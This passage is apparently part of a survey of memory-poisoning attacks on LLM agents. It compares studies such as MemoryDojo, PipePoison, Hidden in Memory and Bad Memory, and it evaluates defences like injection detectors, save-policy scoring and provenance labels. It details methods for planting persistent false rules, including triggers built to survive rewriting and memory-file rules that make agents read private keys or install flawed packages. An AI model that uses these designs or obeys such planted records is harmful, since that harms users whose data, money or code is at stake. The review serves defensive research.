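A planted record can also be retrieved often from a crowded memory without any trigger, if it looks like a useful answer to common requests. Srivastava and He (2025) tested this in *MemoryGraft* on a data analysis agent that saves successful work and consults it when a similar task comes up. Their planted records describe bad shortcuts, such as skipping a validation check, as safe and proven methods. These records made up 10 of the 110 in memory, but 23 of the 48 (47.9%) that the agent retrieved for 12 ordinary requests.

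The agent's search method made planted records easier to retrieve. It combined the top three results of an embedding search with the top three of a keyword search, so a planted record needed to rank in the top three of only one. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the shortcuts, but they measured only what it retrieved. They also wrote all 110 records and the 12 requests. The records got into memory because the agent ran code from an attacker's document, and running that code would have given the attacker more direct ways to do damage.

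### Rewriting at storage

The records in *MemoryGraft* stayed in memory word for word. Many newer memory systems, including Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem, use a language model to pick out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and write it up as short facts or notes. Wang and colleagues found that this often makes AgentPoison fail. The model may drop the trigger as noise, save it separately from the harmful claim, or reword it so that a later request no longer matches. The same process weakens MINJA, because the model shortens the attack's chain of reasoning or splits it across several records.

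Wang and colleagues designed an attack to survive this step by putting the trigger and the harmful claim in one sentence that makes sense only as a whole, so the model tends to save them together. The trigger looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite text. As in AgentPoison, a program adjusts the trigger so that requests containing it are close together in the embedding space and far from ordinary records.

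The table shows how often each attack changed the final answer of a personal assistant with 2,000 legitimate records in memory. If an attack used a trigger, every test request contained it.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | Wang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text stored unchanged | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

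Without the connecting sentence, Mem0 still stored both the trigger and the claim in about half of the attempts, but the attack never changed an answer.

The older attacks scored low partly because of how Wang and colleagues adapted them. By default they planted one record with a single message, whereas Dong and colleagues had used up to 15 attack questions for each victim term. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted MINJA differently and reports success rates of 40% to 53% on Mem0. Rewriting clearly makes these attacks harder, but a rate of 2% or 3% is weak evidence of what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

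Wang and colleagues designed triggers on one embedding model and tested them on others. The attack tended to transfer better to models that give high similarity scores even to unrelated texts. These models place all their embeddings in a narrow part of the space, which Wang and colleagues suggest makes it easier for one record's embedding to be close to those of many requests.

### Attacks without a trigger

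A trigger makes retrieval reliable, but it has to appear in a request or in a document the agent reads. Zang and colleagues study an attacker who uses no trigger and never interacts with the agent. The attacker knows roughly what subject a user will later ask about, publishes a web page or product review, and hopes that an agent will read and store the text.

This attacker faces a trade-off, because wording that makes a text easier to retrieve may also make the system less likely to store its harmful claim. Zang and colleagues ran four existing attacks on four memory systems. When they added wording that resembled future requests, to improve retrieval, the share of attempts in which the system stored the harmful claim fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. The systems then removed some of the added wording when they rewrote the text. Searches returned the attacker's text 93.1% of the time when the researchers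 put it directly into memory, but 77.9% of the time after the system had rewritten it.

The PipePoison attack targets all the stages together. The attacker sets up local copies of several agents and runs a draft containing the claim through each of them. If the agents don't store the claim, a language model revises the draft to make storage more likely. If they store the claim but don't retrieve it, the model revises the draft to make retrieval more likely. The attacker needs no feedback from the real victim.

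Zang and colleagues tested the PipePoison attack on 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. Each memory held 1,000 legitimate records, including some with the correct answers to the test questions. The harmful claim got into memory in 76.1% of attempts, and the agent acted on it in 73.4%. The best earlier attack reached 54.3%. Without an attack, the agents did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time. Searches returned a record derived from the attacker's text in 94.2% of cases. This figure is higher than the 76.1% storage rate because it includes records that had lost the harmful claim.

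The attack also worked on agents that the attacker had not copied. When the agent software, memory system, language model and embedding model all differed from those in the attacker's copies, the success rate was 58% to 64%. Further optimisation raised the rate to 91% on a copied agent but lowered it to between 46% and 58% on others, because the text had overfitted to the copies.

Crowding the memory with legitimate records had only a modest effect. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of these records from 100 to 3,000, the planted record's retrieval rate fell from 99% to 77% in the worst case, and the agents still acted on its claim in 59% to 69% of cases. Limiting the search to a single record had a larger effect, cutting the attack's success rate to between 34% and 39%, but it would also deprive the agent of useful memories.

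These rates apply once the agent has read the attacker's text, which arrived as one of three results from a tool. When the tool returned ten results, success fell to about half, because the agent stored less of the attacker's content. On the open web, the attacker's page would also have to appear among the results.

### The model that writes the memory

Wang and colleagues also tried their attack on Hermes, where the language model that answers the user also decides what to save. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference and then asked about it in a new session. With four of the seven models tested, the recommendation always got into memory and shaped at least 96% of the answers. The final success rate was 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

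Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted record in 88% of cases when a separate memory system wrote it. In Hermes, where the model itself decides what to save, it stored the record in only 20% of attempts. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to save than when it reads records already in memory. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible because a stored note carries fewer signs of its origin than the original message.

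### Repeated consolidation

A planted record that survives the first rewrite can still be altered or discarded later, because some systems keep merging and revising their records. Wang and colleagues planted a record and then ran up to 40 rounds of ordinary conversation while the system consolidated, updated or discarded memories. They measured the attack's success and the agent's accuracy on requests without the trigger.

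| Operation | Attack success after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Accuracy after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consolidation | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Updating | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

Consolidation harmed the agent's ordinary work more than it harmed the attack. The planted record was a compact statement built around a name, which is easy to carry over from one summary to the next, while legitimate memories contained details that the model merged or got wrong. The planted record was also far from the others in the embedding space, so an update aimed at similar records was unlikely to overwrite it. An attacker can help the record survive forgetting by presenting it as important. However, forty rounds is short compared with how long a personal assistant may be in use, and a less carefully designed record might be less likely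 to survive.

Consolidation can damage an agent's memory even when nobody attacks it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. The model's accuracy collapsed as it repeatedly consolidated its experience, although it had the correct solutions at every step. A decline in an agent's performance therefore doesn't prove that someone has planted a record.

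According to *MemForm* (2026), the order in which a system merges its records can also change an agent's later behaviour, even if the system keeps the same experiences, though this depends on how it forms memories. An attacker who could influence the order might do harm using only true records of successful tasks, and checking each record for false or malicious content would not reveal the attack.

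Rewriting can also make a planted claim more persuasive. Lin and colleagues warn that a system may turn a planted record into a general lesson, which then gets higher priority in searches and carries more authority. In tests they cite, the agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied less on the claim in later sessions.

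## How far one planted record reaches in later sessions

Most of the tests described so far end with a single later request that suits the planted record, but many requests from real users are unrelated to what the attacker wrote. *MemoryDojo*, a November 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, therefore follows one exposure through a long series of ordinary tasks. Several other studies from 2026 measure parts of the same process, but their headline rates are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals.

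### One poisoned tool result

*MemoryDojo* consists of 155 trajectories. In each one, an agent works through 3 to 60 tasks in order, starting a new session for each task but keeping the same memory throughout. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and messaging on Slack. Of the trajectories, 93 each stay within a single domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the remaining 31 repeat the mixed series with a memory that already contains about 50 earlier conversations.

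In the standard test, Yang and colleagues attack only once, by appending text to the result of one tool call in the first session. The goal is to give the agent a lasting habit, such as emailing a certain address, recommending a certain hotel or transferring $10 to a certain account.

They compared five memory systems. A-Mem saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. Mem0 extracts short facts. Graphiti builds a network of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has a small core memory that is always in the context, plus archives that it searches. Memora extracts facts and links them to the sessions they came from.

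The table gives the results for single-domain trajectories with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A write counted as successful if the memory held the attacker's text in any form after the session, even a fragment. The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which the system returned some of that content to the model. Later-task reach is the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column shows how many trajectories had at least one such task.

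| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Action rate after retrieval | Later-task reach | Trajectories affected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-Mem | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

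Later-task reach is roughly the product of two other columns:

later-task reach ≈ retrieval rate × action rate after retrieval

For A-Mem, 89.84% × 23.39% gives 21.0%, and for Mem0, 56.70% × 13.93% gives 7.90%. These products exclude any task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted without retrieving the planted content. They match the published figures to within rounding, so such tasks must have been very rare. The retrieval rate already covers every run, including those in which nothing got into memory, so the write rate is not a third factor.

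Four of the systems had action rates between 23% and 24%, so the differences among them came almost entirely from retrieval. Graphiti stored the attacker's content nearly every time but returned it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run, its memory contained the attacker's text word for word, but the search returned extracted facts instead of the stored session, and those facts left out the instruction. Memora's links can have the opposite effect, because a search that finds a harmless fact can follow its link and return the whole session in which the agent read the attack.

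Mem0 had about the same reach as Graphiti, but for different reasons. It stored none of the attack in roughly four runs out of ten, perhaps because the model that extracts facts dropped it. When Mem0 returned planted content, the agent acted on it less often.

The last column helps readers judge whether an attack will affect them at all. With Letta, the affected share of trajectories was barely higher than the affected share of tasks, which suggests that an agent that followed the instruction once usually kept following it. With Graphiti, the effect was more scattered, reaching a quarter of the trajectories but less than 8% of the tasks.

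### The effect of optimisation

Yang and colleagues next had a language model rewrite the attacker's text for each memory system. The model received a description of how the system stores and retrieves records. It then tested drafts on separate practice tasks and got feedback on whether each failure occurred in storage, retrieval or action. The researchers selected the draft that reached the most later tasks, as long as the agent still completed enough of its legitimate tasks.

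| Memory system | Action rate, original text | Action rate, optimised | Later-task reach, original text | Later-task reach, optimised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-Mem | 23.39% | 47.13% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Memora | 23.65% | 32.07% | 20.38% | 29.76% |
| Letta | 23.59% | 64.06% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 13.93% | 29.33% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Graphiti | 23.21% | 30.41% | 7.76% | 9.31% |

The planted record's reach in Letta tripled, even though the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%. Most of the gain came from wording that the model was more likely to obey after retrieving it. Mem0 became more vulnerable at every stage, and its write rate rose to 77%. Graphiti changed little because its search still returned the planted content in only 31% of later sessions.

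Some of the optimised texts had less effect in the session where the agent first read them. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed immediately in 4.3% of runs, down from 23.1%, and with Mem0 in 9.7%, down from 21.0%. A developer who tested only that session would have concluded that the attack had become weaker, even though its reach in later sessions had grown.

High immediate obedience doesn't always lead to high reach in later tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, obeyed the same optimised texts immediately in 48% to 72% of runs, depending on the memory system. Its later-task reach was 48.7% with Memora but 4.9% with Letta and 0.3% with Graphiti. Yang and colleagues tested four models, and Graphiti had the lowest reach with all of them. They always changed the agent's model and the model that writes the memory together, so the results don't show which of the two caused the differences between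 models.

The stronger attack may also have been easier to notice, because the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks with some memory systems. With Letta, it completed 69% of them under the original text and 54% under the optimised text. The share also fell with A-Mem, from 72% to 61%, but not with Graphiti or Memora.

### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues call it persistence when a search returns an entry from the session in which the agent read the attack, and propagation when the search returns a later entry that has picked up the attacker's content.

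If an agent retrieves and obeys a planted rule to forward invoices to an outside address, the record of that session will include the forwarding. A later search may then find the new record, the original rule or both. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves after each session, so an entry cannot spread just because the agent has read it. Its content spreads only if it reappears in the session itself, for example in the agent's actions or answer, or if the system adds it to an older entry during a revision.

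The next table covers only sessions in which planted content came back. The first three columns of figures show where that content came from when the attacker used the original text. The last column shows how often a propagated entry was present after optimisation, alone or with the original entry.

| Memory system | Original entry only | Propagated entry only | Both | Any propagated entry, optimised text |
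|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-Mem | 60.28% | 8.01% | 31.71% | 62.84% |
| Memora | 62.36% | 6.55% | 31.10% | 52.28% |
| Letta | 77.28% | 1.74% | 20.98% | 53.52% |
| Mem0 | 78.11% | 0.87% | 21.02% | 46.06% |
| Graphiti | 81.86% | 5.49% | 12.66% | 37.33% |

On average across the five systems, a propagated entry was present in 28% of these sessions with the original text and 50% with the optimised text. Deleting only the original entry would therefore often have left other copies behind.

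Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement. That would help explain why action rates and propagation rose together. But an agent that obeys more often also creates more records of having obeyed, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the increase in obedience came from the extra copies.

### Other domains and later sessions

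In the 31 mixed trajectories, the agent might retrieve an instruction about bank transfers while comparing rental cars. The table separates tasks in the domain the attacker targeted from all other tasks.

| Memory system | Retrieval, target domain | Retrieval, other domains | Reach, target domain | Reach, other domains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-Mem | 81.97% | 66.00% | 22.34% | 3.54% |
| Memora | 83.98% | 71.24% | 24.04% | 3.24% |
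| Letta | 57.78% | 54.96% | 38.06% | 6.37% |
| Mem0 | 45.15% | 35.64% | 17.57% | 2.72% |
| Graphiti | 30.05% | 7.55% | 10.94% | 0.00% |

All the systems except Graphiti returned the planted content fairly often even when it had nothing to do with the task, but the agent then mostly ignored it. With Letta, retrieval was almost as common outside the target domain as inside it, but the agent acted on the retrieved content 11.6% of the time outside the domain and 65.9% of the time inside it.

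Reach also declined with time for A-Mem, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, and was lower after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten sessions after the exposure. Letta's reach stayed at around 15% throughout, and its retrieval rate stayed above 50%, probably because its core memory is in the context of every session. The evidence for gaps of more than 30 sessions is limited, because only six of the mixed trajectories are long enough to include them. Yang and colleagues ran each with four attacker goals, which makes 24 runs per memory system.

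Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, found a gradual decline over a shorter period when they tested Claude Code after zero, two and four unrelated sessions. Among the cases in which the agent had initially kept the planted rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each model, there were nine cases in which the agent followed the rule straight away but not after four sessions, and three in which it followed the rule only after four sessions.

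### Memories with a history

An empty starting memory favours the attacker, as it did in the tests of MINJA, so Yang and colleagues also tested fuller memories in two ways.

First, they moved the attack to the middle of the single-domain trajectories. With the optimised texts, later-task reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta. It fell less for A-Mem, Memora and Graphiti, and rose slightly for Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

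They then loaded each memory with an average of 48 ordinary conversations before starting the mixed trajectories.

| Memory system | Reach, no history | Reach, with history | Trajectories affected, no history | Trajectories affected, with history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-Mem | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |
| Letta | 14.29% | 0.00% | 37.90% | 0.00% |
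| Mem0 | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |

The write rates hardly changed. Letta still stored some of the attacker's content in 96% of runs, but it returned that content in only 8% of later sessions, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it. Letta was the only system with zero reach in this test, though it had the highest reach in the empty-memory test. Yang and colleagues suspect that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material.

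Memora's two figures, 5.32% of tasks and 45.16% of trajectories, are compatible because the trajectories are long. On average, 21 tasks follow the exposure, and 5.32% of them is about 1.1 tasks per trajectory. Since fewer than half of the trajectories are affected, each affected one has about 2.5 such tasks on average. This is a small share of the agent's work, but an attacker who wants a bank transfer may need to influence only one task.

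The history consisted of general conversations, such as a request for documentary recommendations, and it diluted the attack even though little of it concerned the agent's later tasks. Fifty conversations is a small history for someone who uses an assistant every day, and a larger one might reduce the attack's reach further.

### Conditional and end-to-end rates

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) reported much higher figures. In its attack, the user gives an assistant a document with hidden text that makes the assistant save a false memory about the user. The hidden text comes from a reusable template that a language model optimised, and an attacker can insert any false memory into it. When the assistant itself controlled the memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved false memories about preferences, beliefs or personal details in 99.8% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did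 so in 64.2%. For memories meant to make an agent take harmful actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tested whether agents acted on the false memories. When a request was related to a false memory the agent had retrieved, the agent took or attempted the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the range was 6% to 17%.

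A rate of this kind is conditional: it starts from cases in which the earlier stages have already succeeded. An end-to-end rate counts every attempt, including those in which the assistant saved nothing. To get from one to the other, multiply the stages:

end-to-end rate = write rate × retrieval rate after a write × action rate after retrieval

Pulipaka and colleagues counted retrieval only among successful writes, so here the product must include the write rate. The table applies the formula to agent actions and related requests. In these tests, the attack was fixed to one version and a language model chose which memories to retrieve.

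| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | End to end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 has the highest conditional rates but by far the lowest end-to-end rate. It saved the false memory in 3 of 100 attempts and acted on it all three times, but three cases are too few to say much about how it treats such memories. In the larger test, where every case began with the false memory already in place, it acted on the memory in 60% of cases.

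Attack types can also rank differently for planting than for later use. Memories intended to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but every model acted on them more often than on any other kind once they were planted. Measuring only how often models act on memories already planted would make data theft look like the attacker's best choice.

For unrelated requests, the measured end-to-end rates were between 0% and 5%. Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated a rate of 27.5% for Gemini with an embedding search, which returned the planted memory even for unrelated agent tasks. This estimate is doubtful because its action rate comes from only 12 sessions, in all of which the language model had judged the memory relevant. When the researchers put all memories in the context, the end-to-end rate for Gemini was 7%.

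The researchers also tried the attack on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They had picked these examples from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that the method works on real products but do not give a general success rate.

Wang, Feng and colleagues published the counts needed to compare overall and conditional rates. OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Code with GPT-5 each followed the planted rule in 330 of 576 attempts, or 57.3%. OpenClaw had kept the rule in 432 attempts and Claude Code in 528, so they followed it in 76.4% and 62.5% of those attempts, respectively. The headline range in *MemHarmBench*, 59% to 76%, uses the conditional rate, which makes OpenClaw look more vulnerable even though the attack succeeded equally often against both.

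### MPBench

Dash and colleagues also report their results in two stages. They ran the 3,240 test cases in their benchmark, MPBench, on OpenClaw and Hermes with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the attack got into memory in 50.46% of cases. When it did, it influenced the answer to a related request in a later session 41.05% of the time. They call the second figure a retrieval success rate, but it measures changed behaviour, so it is not comparable with the retrieval rate in *MemoryDojo*.

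The averages combine two agents with very different results. The attacks had a write rate of 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes, and a later-influence rate of 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the products gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Dash and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its memory sooner. It also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas in their tests OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the agent chose to call a search tool. The gap was largest for false statements that read like ordinary facts and contain no command, which Hermes stored in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%.

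### Rules already in memory files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, put malicious rules directly into coding agents' memory files, because their early attempts to make the agents overwrite those files from outside content did not easily succeed. In practice, a user could also introduce such a rule by copying someone else's configuration file from the internet. They tested each combination of model and rule ten times, using two Anthropic models in Claude Code and two OpenAI models in OpenAI's Codex.

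One rule required the agent to add code to every new program file to read the user's private login key. Another required it to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and a third required it to recommend a particular credit card.

| Model | Key-reading code | Flawed package | Credit card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
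| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so the columns do not show which kind of harm is easiest to cause. The rates are also imprecise because each cell had only ten trials. When the researchers repeated the first test on Haiku as part of a longer experiment, the model added the key-reading code in 60% of trials instead of 80%.

In that longer experiment, the agent worked on a related task, then an unrelated one, then another related one. Haiku added the key-reading code in 60% of the first sessions and 100% of the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the program file from the first session, which already contained the code and made it look normal. This resembles propagation, except that the code spread through the user's project instead of the agent's memory, so cleaning the memory file would not have removed the code.

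Haiku installed the flawed package in 80% of the first sessions and 10% of the last. The rate fell only because the package was usually already installed, so the drop doesn't show that the planted record had lost influence.

A rule sometimes stayed in the file after a model refused to follow it. Opus 4.7 never added the key-reading code, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten series. In the credit card test, it recognised the rule as a likely injection, ignored it and asked whether the user wanted to delete it. That respects the user's control over the file, but the rule remains if the user doesn't act, and a weaker model may follow it in a later session. GPT-5.2 did not install the flawed package in either of these experiments, but in one case it copied the instruction into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session, where the rule would be more prominent.

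### Why results differ between studies

Several of these studies use OpenClaw, and the end-to-end rates range from 3% to 91%. The table compares how the attacker's content got into memory and how it came back in later sessions.

| Study | End-to-end rate | How the content got in | How it came back |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | about 5% | Text in outside content, some of it labelled as untrusted | The agent had to search its memory |
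| Pulipaka and colleagues | 3–66% | Optimised text in a document | A language model selected it for a related request |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | 57–63% | The user asked the agent to adopt a convention | The researchers restored the memory files for a closely matching task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 21–91% | Emails from a model trained to write them | Mostly through files that load in every session |

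In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, only the later session ran on OpenClaw. The studies also used different models, but their set-ups alone would produce large differences in results. Wang, Feng and colleagues made it unusually easy to get the rule into memory. The user's first request told the agent to adopt a workflow rule from a file, and if the agent did not save the rule, the researchers sent a follow-up message. Zhang and colleagues had excluded false records that OpenClaw tended to ignore.

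Wang, Feng and colleagues also ran a stricter test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in Claude Code. The agent saw a seller's image on a web page once, without a follow-up message, and only its memory carried over to the next session. The image contained a request to remember to rank that seller's product first. The agent kept the request in 52.5% of all attempts and later followed it in 40.0% of all attempts, compared with 2.5% when the image contained no attack.

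The software around a model can matter as much as the model in determining whether false memories are saved. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved them almost every time in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but less often in set-ups modelled on Claude or Gemini. When a separate model read the conversation and decided what to save, the write rate on the same conversations was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

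## Defences for memory stored as text

A developer can try to stop a planted record at any of the four stages of the memory cycle. Filters at the write stage are the most thoroughly tested defence. They catch text that reads like a command far more often than they catch a plausible false fact. Many defences at the later stages require information about where a record came from, which current systems rarely track.

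### Filters on what the agent reads and saves

Developers already have detectors for prompt injection, and the easiest defence is to run one on outside text before it can reach memory. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on the attacks in MPBench and on harmless text. They call an attack strong-signal if its wording could reveal it, for example because it orders the agent to remember something. A weak-signal attack looks like an ordinary fact, a past success or a routine step in a task.

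| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

Adapting the detectors to memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's overall rate rose to 47.67%, but it flagged more harmless text and caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, got worse.

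A change of tone can be enough to defeat a detector. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) ran PromptArmor's method with a ChatGPT model on two versions of their attack emails. The method detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a filter on false statements that contained no instructions. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a model invented three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the invented exchanges gave the number as 15. The filter, part of a memory product made by Karunanidhi's own company, rejected none of the 360 false records, although it had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. The share of questions answered correctly fell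 from 85% to 30%.

Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter would not have helped, because nothing in the wording distinguishes the false number from the true one. A filter that could look up the playlists would catch this record, but many memories, such as a preference for short replies, have no outside source to check them against.

### Stricter rules for saving

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, has a model answer specific questions about each candidate memory. It offers three save policies. The loosest asks only whether the memory would be useful. In the middle one, the model gives scores between 0 and 1 for the memory's utility (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o), and a program then calculates:

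usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The program saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger's email has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the program rejects it. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so if a stranger's email gives a false new address for a colleague, the address has a vulnerability of 0.08. If the model also rates the address as essential (u = 1), its usefulness is at least 0.6, and the program saves it even if its reliability is 0. Torres and colleagues use a false change of address as their example when they explain the attack. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this policy still admitted at least 70% of the planted memories.

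The strictest policy has one model score each memory on a seven-item checklist, and rejects any memory that scores badly on potential for harm, whatever its other scores. A second model then reviews the scores and source details for signs that the memory's text manipulated the first model. This policy admitted 15% of planted memories on average with the three stronger models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist.

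A developer can also tell the agent not to save anything from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a plain instruction, an automatically optimised instruction, markers around untrusted text with a reminder not to save from it, and the plain instruction combined with the markers. The table shows how often models saved false memories about preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the defended tests, the attacker had re-optimised the attack with access to the defended prompt.

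| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Markers | Plain instruction and markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 93.2% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 90.4% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
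| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 67.4% | 56.4% |

No option worked for every model. Markers nearly stopped the attack on Kimi but not on DeepSeek, for which the optimised instruction worked better. Testing only the original attack would also have been misleading, because the optimised instruction held Kimi to 6.2% until the attacker adapted. The instructions seem to reduce usefulness only slightly, since with either kind the models still saved what users directly asked them to save.

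An application can enforce the same rule in code by disabling the memory tool once outside text has entered the conversation. This doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it has to cover every route by which outside text can enter. OpenAI's version covered connected services such as Gmail but missed shared files, and attackers got around Google's safeguard by waiting for the user's next message. The block would therefore have to last for the rest of the session and apply to any summary written afterwards. This would make an assistant that handles email less useful, because it could no longer save a changed deadline from a message to memory.

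Asking the user to confirm each write would preserve more of that usefulness, but a reply in the chat is weak evidence of consent. MPBench includes attacks that, like the one on Gemini, treat an ordinary reply as permission to save. These attacks wrote to memory in 67.89% of cases on OpenClaw and 76.00% on Hermes. A separate dialog showing the exact text and its source would be harder to exploit, but a user might still approve a record that looks like an ordinary fact. The benchmarks discussed here can't measure how often users would do this, because no person approves the writes.

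### Records that are harmless one at a time

A write filter usually judges one record at a time. The benchmark *MemPoison*, by Gao, Xia and colleagues, includes attacks that spread a false claim over several records. In one example, the attacker mentions in separate conversations that there are two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that it is at a certain address. An agent that later retrieves all three records may send the user's software to the attacker. The benchmark also includes dormant records, which take effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent is preparing a month-end report.

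The table shows how often each kind of attack changed the agents' behaviour, averaged over ten models, and how accurate the agents were when not attacked.

| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Dormant record | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
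| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| All three | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated single-record attacks but left more than a fifth of the combined ones. Weighing records by the reliability of their source worked better against combined attacks than single-record ones, probably because a combined attack fails if the search leaves out any of its pieces. When all the pieces got past the write defences and the agent retrieved them together, they caused the harmful behaviour 83.6% of the time.

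The example also shows that whether a record seems harmless depends on what information the filter has. The record with the address is the dangerous one, and a filter could catch it if it had a list of the company's real servers.

### Source labels, separation and expiry

A provenance label shows which channel a memory arrived through, such as the user's own message, a web page or another agent, but not whether the memory is true. In the product Karunanidhi tested, the software assigns the label when it saves the memory. Whoever writes the memory can lower its trust level but cannot raise it above their own.

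The label also has to survive rewriting. Suppose an agent condenses a stranger's email and a conversation with the user into one note. If the system labels the note as the agent's own work, the stranger's claim becomes trusted. Karunanidhi cites a 2026 paper by Louck that calls this laundering and describes two other methods: getting a trusted tool to repeat the claim, and fabricating corroboration for it. Louck gives a machine-checked proof that no defence can withstand laundering if it infers a record's authority from its content or derivation history. The system therefore has to fix a record's origin when it writes the record.

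A cautious system could give every merged note the trust level of its least trusted source. After enough merging, though, much of the user's genuine information would also count as untrusted.

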